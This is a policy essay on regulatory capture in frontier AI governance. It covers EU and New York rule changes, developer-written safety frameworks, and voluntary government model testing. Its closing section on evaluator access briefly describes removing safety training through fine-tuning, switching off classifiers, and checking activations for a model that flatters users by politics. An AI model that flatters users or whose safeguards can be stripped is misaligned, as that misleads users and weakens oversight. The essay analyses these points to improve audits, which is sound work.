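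Much of the argument has been about whether Amodei is sincere. Sacks charges, in Fortune's (2026) summary, that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, an investor, defended the company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on long experience of corporate claims and judged that its leaders weren't faking their fears. I would be surprised if sincerity settled much, since an honest executive can propose a rule that happens to ruin a rival. Accusers have interests too, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies' accusations of capture, citing investors and developers who opposed regulation.

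### Interviews, news counts and comment files

Research on AI companies' influence has so far relied mostly on what people say about it. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people, of whom 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, and 10 mentioned industry's influence on academics. Nine raised information management, in which companies withhold facts or share only the flattering ones. One example was that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Most interviewees still did not believe that American AI policy was captured.

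Interviews are a reasonable way to find out about private meetings, but a mention in 15 of 17 interviews shows how many experts were worried, not how many rules changed. The interviewers chose people partly through referrals and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They also showed each person a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. In early 2024, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on these models, so nobody could have seen a standard drift in use.

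In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 conference paper, Birhane, Angius and colleagues grouped 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed in part on 44 and had nothing in common on 35, then discussed their differences and settled on a final set. This much disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply, even for people who helped write them.

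The choice of articles also made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own discussion forum, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. For the revolving door, the figures were 24% and 5%. Neither sample measures how common lobbying is, because companies lobby mostly in private and reporters write about what is new. The taxonomy is also broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. For instance, it includes companies ignoring copyright law, which may be illegal but doesn't turn any regulation toward the industry. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their counts don't show what caused any regulatory outcome. The paper is most useful as a checklist for investigating a particular rule.

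Public comments leave a better record. In "Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture" (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that a company can gain control of a rule through the sheer quantity of information it submits. An American agency has to consider all significant comments, and a court may strike down its rule if it ignores one. Comments can be any length, so a company with a lot at stake can file thousands of technical pages, and the agency will spend its time answering them. Groups with small staffs can't keep up and stop taking part, so the agency hears fewer objections to the company's position.

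An agency with five people who each read 50 pages a day can get through 15,000 pages in 60 working days. If companies file 20,000 pages, the staff have to decide before they can finish reading. Information capture resembles capture by sophistication, but it works by volume, so it can overwhelm a regulator who would understand every page. The information doesn't have to be false or even one-sided. But much of the method's power comes from the threat of a lawsuit, and most American standards for frontier AI are voluntary guidance, which a company would have less reason to challenge in court.

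In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand. For comments of equal length, civil-society groups, universities, governments and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as individual companies, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to their associations.

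About half of the comments from businesses cited the business's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, representing several kinds of organisation, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not yet gone through peer review. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

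I think this conclusion goes further than the method allows. Wagner's theory is about volume, but the comparison holds comment length constant. A company that filed 200 pages with 100 citations would look less well documented than a charity that filed two pages with three, but its comment would take far longer to answer. The researchers also left out appended reports, where a company would put most of its technical material. And a comment can be hard to follow without citing anything. The study better supports a narrower point, that businesses don't back up their comments with more published evidence than their opponents do. It doesn't cover private meetings, and because many of the proposals have not led to rules, nobody could check whether the comments had any effect.

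### Two texts, draft by draft

We can get closer to measuring drift by comparing successive versions of a rule with what companies asked for. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and the AI Office organised the process. Close to a thousand participants could comment, and model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

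Birhane and colleagues write that the code became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. They rely on a commentary by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), which warned against a faulty code. They are referring to the treatment of large-scale discrimination, which the first draft listed as a systemic risk and the March 2025 draft moved to a list of risks that signatories might consider. The Act partly supports the move, because it defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate.

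The final code partly reversed this loosening. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination isn't one of them, but signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the deletion. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained in February 2025 that the draft's requirements were unworkable. In July he said the final code went far beyond the Act, and Meta refused to sign it. These complaints are too general to show that Meta or anyone else asked for this deletion. Civil-society groups had asked for the opposite.

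External testing is easier to judge because the industry's request was specific. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, objected in March 2025 that the draft still included burdensome external risk assessments. The final code kept external evaluation before release, with exceptions for models about as safe as one already assessed and for developers that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The industry did not get what it wanted, though the exceptions could become important if developers use them often.

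New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, changed much more. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, which they finished doing in spring 2026.

| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | After amendment, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | Looser |
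| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | Looser |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban | Looser |
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Mixed |
| Time limit for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
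| State oversight office | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Stricter |
| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | Later |

The governor asked for the changes after lobbying by the technology industry, according to TechCrunch's report on the signing. Her office said New York was building on California's law to create a common benchmark for the leading technology states. In June 2025, Clark of Anthropic had complained that the bill seemed to allow fines of millions of dollars for minor technical infractions, which he called a risk to smaller companies. The bill applied only to developers that had spent $100 million on computing, so few small companies would have faced the fines.

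New York's fine for a first violation, in millions of dollars, fell from *t*₀ = 10 to *t*₁ = 1. The change was made for consistency with California, which is not evidence about risk, so *e* = 0 and *u* = −9. Developers wanted lower fines, so by the definition in the first section the whole change is drift. It could still be a sensible political choice. Two sets of rules for the same few companies cost money without necessarily making anyone safer, and an elected governor made the decision in public. But consistency explains only why the two fines should match. New York could have asked California to raise its fine, and no common benchmark required New York to drop its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

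The evidence for capture is incomplete. The change followed lobbying and favored the lobbyists, but Carpenter and Moss also ask whether the lobbying plausibly caused it. To answer that, an investigator would need to compare the governor's first list of amendments with what companies sent her, and find out whether she had intended to follow California anyway. The new oversight office and the 72-hour limit, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, also count against the idea that the industry dictated the text.

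### A standard that the developer can rewrite

Some laws leave the content of a standard to the developer. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The developer can change the framework without the state's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

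When a law makes another document binding, lawyers call it incorporation by reference. The document usually comes from a technical committee, where several companies have to agree on it. Under SB 53, the company that has to obey the document writes it. In the notation for drift, the developer chooses both the request *a* and the new standard *t*₁, so it can always get what it asks for without influencing anyone in government or needing legislators to vote.

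A rewritten version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The old policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy was more demanding in some respects, since it added regular risk reports and a roadmap for safety work. But Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition, not because anyone had found that the models were less dangerous than the company had thought, so this part of the change counts as drift.

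The legal effect was probably small, because Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and treated the scaling policy as voluntary. If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, California could have fined the company for breaking it on 23 February, but not for doing the same thing a few days later under the new text. A developer that foresees this can protect itself by keeping its more demanding promises out of the legal document, or by including them and removing them when they become inconvenient.

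The arrangement still has advantages. Developers know their own models best, and a fixed rule would soon be out of date. A developer that could never relax its promises would make very cautious ones. The duty to publish reasons lets outsiders see each change, and California can punish false statements about whether a company follows its framework. The European code gives public officials a larger role, since signatories send their frameworks and later updates to the AI Office, which can find a framework inadequate.

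### Why rules get harder to tighten as the industry grows

*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) argues that as the industry grows, a government becomes less likely to succeed in strengthening a standard that turns out to be too weak. People learn what harm a technology does mainly by using it, so the government needs the industry to grow before it knows which rules to write. But as the industry grows, it also gains employees, money, public sympathy and a presence in more electoral districts, all of which it can use to resist new rules.

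The government can impose a well-informed rule only if it learns what the right rule is while the industry is still too small to block it. Good testing before release lets the government learn this when the industry is smaller, because officials find out about some dangers without waiting for people to suffer them. If the industry grows large enough to block the rule first, the government has to choose between an early rule that may be wrong and a late one that it can't pass.

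Callander adds that the first companies to succeed in the market are also the first to gain political influence. They can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach, and later companies may copy that approach to avoid a fight. For example, a standard for frontier AI might assume that developers always control access to their models. Open-weight developers would then have to become more like their closed rivals, even if someone could have found a safe way to release weights.

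The chapter offers a theory but no data on AI. Its main cautionary example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Birhane and colleagues note that AI companies and their investors have since pledged tens of millions of dollars to their own political groups. But growth can also turn the public against an industry. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that voters expressed unhappiness about AI in the midterm elections, and that Democrats, whose leaders have called for legislation, will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. President Trump may still refuse to sign the bills they pass.

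Amodei, by contrast, worries that political institutions will be too slow in this race. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello, and argues for legislating soon. On Callander's account, early legislation has a drawback that Amodei's critics would recognise, which is that the companies already at the frontier have the most influence over it.

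Callander hopes that the industry will split into competing political camps, because companies that lobby against each other reveal facts that officials could not otherwise get. The dispute over open weights already works a little like this, since Anthropic has reason to publicise the dangers of releasing weights and Meta has reason to expose any exaggeration. Officials will not get this help on questions where every developer has the same interest, such as how much a new test would cost them.

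## Government evaluators that depend on consent and political support

Even a well-drafted standard does little if developers withhold their most worrying models from the evaluator. No British or American law forces a frontier developer to submit a model for government testing, so UK AISI and CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026) need the developers' consent. They also need politicians who will fund them and let them publish. Either kind of dependence can make an evaluator timid, but the remedies differ, because a law that guaranteed access to models would not protect a director whom the White House can dismiss.

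### Testing only what developers hand over

Voluntary testing could work almost as well as compulsory testing if everyone could see who had refused, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four developers know how dangerous their own models are, with scores from safest to most dangerous of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and an evaluator publishes the score of every model it receives. The developer with the lowest score volunteers, because customers would otherwise assume that its model was average. Customers then expect the other three scores to average 30, so the developer with a score of 20 also volunteers. The developer with a score of 30 follows for the same reason, and everyone can infer that the remaining model is the most dangerous.

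It works only if customers know the results and who took part. In the United States, they may know neither, because the framework for testing models' hacking abilities, in place since August 2026, is voluntary and can be kept secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether they participated. The developer with the 40 can therefore skip testing and look no different from the others. If the evaluator judges what is normal from the models it receives, it will also put the average danger at 20 instead of 25.

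Some developers have good reasons to volunteer anyway. Government testers may find a flaw before criminals do, and a company may want to work with defence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists closer collaboration as a benefit of taking part. It also notes that companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and the results of earlier attempts to make it misbehave. A company with something to hide would mind those questions most. The report also warns of gaps if major developers decline, the government defines the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

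A developer can limit government testing without refusing it, by handing over a model a few days before release or supplying an early version that differs from the final one. It can still say that the government tested the model.

The framework's tests also cover only cyberattacks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. On 10 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had shut down several possible attempts to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons. A model that was good at such research but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework, even if its developer was willing to submit it. CAISI's separate agreements with developers are broader and include biological risks.

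### What a damaging report costs the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on consent has to think about the next model before it publishes a damaging finding about this one. A simple repeated choice illustrates the problem, with invented numbers. Publishing brings a gain of *g* now, which is the value of the warning. With probability *p*, the developer responds by ending access that would have been worth *a* in every later period. The evaluator values a benefit one period away at *d* times the same benefit today. The expected loss is therefore *p* × *a* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), and publishing pays only if

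*g* > *p* × *a* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 1, then *d*/(1 − *d*) = 9. The table shows the condition for three values of *p*. The last two columns are based on the assumptions that the evaluator finds something damaging in half of all models and that the gains from publishing are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Chance of losing access, *p* | Publish only if *g* is above | Share of damaging findings published | Chance that there was a damaging finding if the evaluator publishes nothing |
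|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 55% | 31% |
| 0 (access guaranteed by law) | 0 | 100% | 0% |

If publication is certain to end access, the evaluator publishes a warning only when it is worth more than nine periods of access. The evaluator then withholds 90% of its damaging findings, and the public learns almost nothing from its silence. People would put the chance of a damaging finding at 50% before hearing from the evaluator, and silence would lower that estimate only to 47%.

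The condition is hardest to meet for evaluators that give the most weight to the future. With *d* = 0.5, a warning would need to be worth only 1 to meet it. An office with a 30% chance of closing each period, regardless of what it published, would use *d* = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and need a warning worth about 1.7. The threshold also depends on whether developers act together. If a report on one company led five similar companies to withdraw, *a* would be 5, and with *p* = 1 and *d* = 0.9 the warning would have to be worth 45.

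Keeping a flaw out of public reports can be the right decision. A tester can tell the developer privately and get the flaw fixed, which may do more good than a public report followed by years without access. But the developer then decides whether to fix it, and nobody outside can check.

It's hard to say how large *p* is in practice. Withdrawing after a bad report would look suspicious if the public heard about it. A developer might also worry about how the government would respond, because the government had already blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that episode affects companies' compliance with the voluntary system. A company that volunteers because it fears a worse alternative is not entirely free to leave, which would make *p* smaller.

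For foreign models that anyone can download, *p* is zero because the developer cannot withdraw access. An evaluator that follows the condition would therefore publish more freely about these models than about models from the domestic companies it relies on. A reader who saw only its published reports could wrongly conclude that the foreign models were worse.

### The terms that are public

The American arrangements began in August 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each agreement as a memorandum of understanding, under which the institute, which later became CAISI, would receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

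CAISI has since renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reprints the announcement, which allows for tests before and after release, testing in classified settings and evaluators from other agencies. The announcement does not mention a minimum testing period or indicate whether a developer may object to a report or whether CAISI may object to a release.

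The June 2026 executive order, as published in the Federal Register, lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it, so three days would also comply. Access comes with confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. Developers also help the government choose the trusted partners, and the Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for choosing them.

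The details were left to the August framework, and the administration has kept them from the public. On 3 August the White House said the framework was ready but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

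Reports differ on what developers saw of the White House's AI framework in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article relaying Axios' reporting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta had not seen details before a briefing on 4 August. Both could be right if the companies had read a draft but not the final text.

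If the three companies did comment on the draft, they helped write the rules for their own tests. This is normal in a consultation, and few people know more about testing frontier models than the developers do. But outsiders can't tell whether, or how far, the comments moved the framework toward the developers' preferences, because the administration hasn't published the draft, the comments or the final text. In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to release the framework.

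| Arrangement | Timing | Confidentiality | Publication of results | Objecting to a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Before and after public release; no announced minimum | Testing may take place in classified settings | No announced duty; reports on models stopped in June 2026 | No announced right |
| Executive order 14409 and the August framework | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Nondisclosure requirements; framework unpublished | Neither side has to publish or confirm that it took part | The order authorises no compulsory licence or clearance |
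| UK AISI | Before release for some models; no legal minimum | A matter for agreement with each developer | Its own research, and findings that developers print | No legal power |

Under these rules, the public hears about a review mainly when the company chooses to discuss it. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His statement shows that at least one leading developer took part. But a company embarrassed by the process could have said nothing, so a series of positive announcements would be weak evidence that the tests were going well.

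### Two evaluators that both need consent

UK AISI depends on developers' consent as much as CAISI, its American counterpart, but far more of its work reaches the public. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI also had access to frontier models, so the need for consent can't explain the whole difference.

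Developers write the system cards, so we should read them with caution. A company may be happy to report a flaw it has already fixed, since this makes its testing look thorough. We can't tell from the cards whether UK AISI also found problems that the developers left out. Still, the cards show that a voluntary evaluator can find faults in a company's model, have some of them published, and still receive the company's next model.

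Money is another possible explanation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's annual allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports that the British institute, UK AISI, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The ratios differ because Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both ratios imply that UK AISI has a budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

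CAISI's smaller budget would explain fewer findings, but probably not their complete absence from the system cards. Transformer's sources said CAISI was still testing models in the summer of 2026. It may have given developers its findings privately, or concentrated on dangers that developers prefer not to discuss. UK AISI also has a stronger political position. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with other British agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

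No dedicated law sets out the American centre's duties, so an administration can change them easily. A bill before the House of Representatives in June would have written CAISI's existing role into law and raised its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. A more ambitious draft would have authorised $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI seems to receive. Some legislators have discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote economic growth.

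Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI's tests may be rigorous but aren't independent of industry, because they depend on voluntary agreements. This is a fair description of the risk, which UK AISI also faces. But CAISI's reports stopped in June on the administration's orders, and no developer is known to have withdrawn its models in response to a report.

Political dependence needs its own term in the publication condition. Suppose publishing a finding also leads the government to punish the evaluator with probability *r*, by dismissing its director or cutting its budget, for example. If the punishment costs the evaluator *b* in every later period, publishing pays only if

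*g* > (*p* × *a* + *r* × *b*) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If the law guarantees access, *p* is zero. But if *r* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, a warning still has to be worth more than 4.5, the same threshold as when the evaluator had a 50% chance of losing access. If legislators guarantee access but do nothing about political control, the evaluator could therefore publish no more than before.

The two pressures should have different effects. An evaluator that fears losing access will be lenient toward every developer whose models it needs. One that fears the president will be lenient toward companies he likes and may be harsh toward companies he doesn't. In principle, an outsider could distinguish the two pressures by comparing how an evaluator treats equally dangerous models from different companies.

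### The American record in 2026

The administration intervened in CAISI's work several times during the year.

| Date | What happened | What is known about the reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days | Transformer mentions the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer, as part of the reason |
| May | The Commerce Department took details of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website | It gave no explanation |
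| June | The administration stopped CAISI from publishing reports on models | No public explanation; Congress began asking for one in August |
| Autumn | CAISI became CAISSI | President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" |
| By early November | CAISSI officials received a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials described it; the White House did not answer specific questions |

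Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director.

The removal of Burns is better evidence of political control than of capture. Developers in general had no obvious reason to object to a respected researcher from one of their own companies, and he had published nothing as director that could have offended them. Anthropic's rivals might have worried that he would favour his old employer, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked for his removal.

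The website deletion is hard to interpret because the department has not explained it. CAISI continued testing, so the agreements apparently remained in force. A company may have disliked the publicity, or the administration may have wanted to avoid committing to a plan while it drafted the executive order.

Stopping the reports is the act that most resembles a favour to the industry. Developers gain if nobody publishes bad results about their models, and the public loses a source to compare with the companies' own system cards. But the order also had a plausible security reason. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, relaying reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, places the order amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on a model's hacking abilities might help attackers, which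 would justify removing the dangerous details or delaying publication, though probably not stopping every report.

We also can't tell from the halt how willing CAISI had been to publish findings that might jeopardize its access to models. If most of its reports covered foreign models, publishing them posed little risk to that access. Someone would have to compare its unpublished results with what it released to find out whether it had been holding back findings about American developers.

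The renaming did not change developers' costs or obligations. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page on the institute's website that was last revised on 30 September 2026, uses the president's wording. This is evidence that the agency follows presidential instructions even on small matters, but it might still resist pressure over a test result.

The executive order is a better place to look for drift toward developers. President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR calls the version he signed on 2 June scaled back. In *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, the law firm Linklaters also describes the final order as friendlier to industry than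 the leaked drafts had suggested.

The text therefore moved in developers' direction within two weeks, while concern about the models was growing. This looks like drift if the order is compared with the draft, but the draft was never binding, and the order added a review process to the policy then in force. The president said he had dropped the first version because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. An elected president may hold that view without any developer's encouragement. To show capture, an investigator would need to know whether Sacks was passing on companies' requests or giving his own opinion.

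### The blocking of Mythos and Fable

The clearest test of these explanations is the administration's treatment of Anthropic's models, because it hurt a leading developer. Anthropic had announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. It held back a general release and shared the model with 50 organisations so they could repair their software. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that when Anthropic proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

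The second reason, unrelated to testing, was that the government was a customer as well as a supervisor and wanted enough of the product for itself. A presidential memorandum of 5 June later directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A government in this position has reason both to control who else gets a model and to stay on good terms with the company that makes it.

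In June Anthropic released a public version with extra safeguards. The Commerce Department then used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Another White House official, Ryan Baasch, kept pushing for demands friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views.

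Developers as a group are unlikely to have wanted the block, because Anthropic lost a product and the others saw that the government could do the same to them. If this was capture, it must have been by Anthropic's competitors, who could hope to win its customers. That is possible, since business leaders were present, but Transformer doesn't name them, and having access to the president doesn't mean they asked him to block a rival's model.

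The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, which suggests it didn't simply punish Anthropic and protect everyone else. It could still have treated the companies unequally, because a short delay harms a developer much less than losing a model already on sale.

Another possible explanation is hostility to Anthropic, which fits the removal of Burns two months earlier. But several officials around the president were fighting over the decision, so it may not simply reflect his wishes. If Wiles and Bessent were carrying out his wishes when they sought to restore access, then either the block went beyond what he wanted or he changed his mind.

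Perhaps the administration blocked the models because it thought they were dangerous. Anthropic's own announcement supported that view, and an honest government might well have stopped a model that could break into widely used software. CAISI's tests, however, apparently had little influence on the decision, although its director reportedly received a briefing on the technical details. Officials might have relied on tests by another agency, such as the NSA, but nobody has published any.

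The public record shows that the Commerce Department acted, that several factions tried to influence it, and that the government's main testing office had a marginal role. It doesn't show whether a rival asked for the block or whether the danger justified it. CAISI's results for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 on the same tests would help a great deal. If OpenAI's model had proved equally dangerous and gone on sale after a delay, the danger alone could not explain the difference in treatment. If Anthropic's models had proved much more capable of attacks, the suspicion of favouritism would weaken. The public can't make that comparison because of the halt on CAISI's reports, which began the same month.

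### Who wanted a weaker evaluator?

By August 2026, according to ABC News, at least one leading developer, OpenAI, had asked Congress for more money and support for the American centre. This counts against the view that the administration weakened the centre because developers told it to, since a company that wanted no government testing would probably not have asked Congress to fund more of it.

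OpenAI could have made the request without wanting a strict evaluator. A well-funded federal centre might produce endorsements that customers trust, and could help a company argue that state laws were unnecessary. OpenAI could also want the centre to have more engineers but keep its findings private. A better test of its intentions would be whether it asked for the reports to resume, and whether it would accept publication of results about its own models without having a right to object.

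Other developers may have wanted something different, but no public source shows what they asked for in private. Anthropic could have welcomed a stronger CAISI as protection from decisions made by the president's advisers. A company with better political connections would have needed that protection less.

The arrangement reported in November could make developers' requests even harder to trace. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that CAISI's findings will be softened to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. UK AISI's experience partly supports the second view, since close links to the prime minister have not stopped it from publishing.

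But the British institute has a secure budget by comparison, and its links to the prime minister's office are public. The American request was informal, and reporters learned of it from former officials who feared repercussions for current staff. The White House has also put a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to President Trump and Wiles, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Nobody has said that CAISSI will report to this group. If it did, its staff would answer to people whose job is to keep American models ahead, even when their findings might delay those models.

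In that case, developers would not need to approach the evaluator. They could persuade the White House, which would then instruct the evaluator's staff. Political control and capture would become parts of the same process, and records of the evaluator's own meetings would show nothing unusual. An investigator would instead have to find out who met the president's advisers before an instruction arrived, what they asked for, and whether the evaluator's staff had recommended something else.

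## What access to model weights and test tools changes

A developer's consent and government support don't guarantee that an evaluator will learn much about a model. One evaluator may spend four days typing questions to a model while another spends two months examining its internal computations, and both can truthfully report that they tested it before release. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that readers can't interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had. As far as the public knew at the time, outside testers of closed models mostly just sent questions and read the answers.

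Black-box access allows only queries, white-box access gives full access to the model, and "grey-box" covers everything in between. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) as a white-box technique, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies most fine-tuning as grey-box. A report that an evaluator had grey-box access therefore doesn't establish whether the evaluator could fine-tune the model.

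### From queries to company records

The most limited form of access lets an evaluator query the finished product. This is enough to check a claim such as "our chatbot refuses to help people make nerve agents", because the evaluator sees what a customer would see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. Queries show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access.

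Querying a model can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular request once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who tries 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it, and more attempts won't help if the fault appears only with a wording nobody has thought of. Some developers have let outsiders see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator could then detect a one-in-1,000 chance of a one-word answer with a single query, though longer answers are harder to assess this way.

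A model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to carry it out, so developers can give evaluators a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse such requests. They can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers. Evaluators can then check the claim that a model would be of little use to a criminal even if its safeguards failed. They can also measure how much protection the classifiers add by comparing results with them on and off.

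Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, with details of how the safeguards work and where they are weak. This lets evaluators focus on the most likely gaps. A low score from a model tested without safeguards still doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since the evaluator may have prompted it poorly or given it the wrong tools.

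Fine-tuning tests the stronger claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability and hasn't just been trained not to show it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. Such tests are especially important for models that customers can modify. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) criticised Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 3, an open-weight model, because it tested whether the model complied with harmful requests but didn't account for users removing its safeguards through cheap fine-tuning.

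Fine-tuning results can mislead in both directions. A model may still fail because the evaluator chose poor examples or ran out of time, and it may succeed because the fine-tuning gave it an ability it didn't have before.

Full white-box access lets an evaluator inspect a model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and its gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would alter the result. With gradients, the evaluator can search for weak points systematically instead of guessing. The evaluator can also change the activations directly, which sometimes brings out behaviour that no ordinary question would.

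Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An evaluator who can only query the model has to look for flattery in its responses. An evaluator with white-box access can also check whether the model's activations differ between users who say they are liberal and users who say they are conservative. If nothing inside the model separates the two groups, it is unlikely to be treating them differently. But methods for reading activations are still imperfect, so an evaluator who finds no difference may have looked for the wrong pattern. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on closed models as of January 2026, and most of the evidence that these methods work comes from open models.

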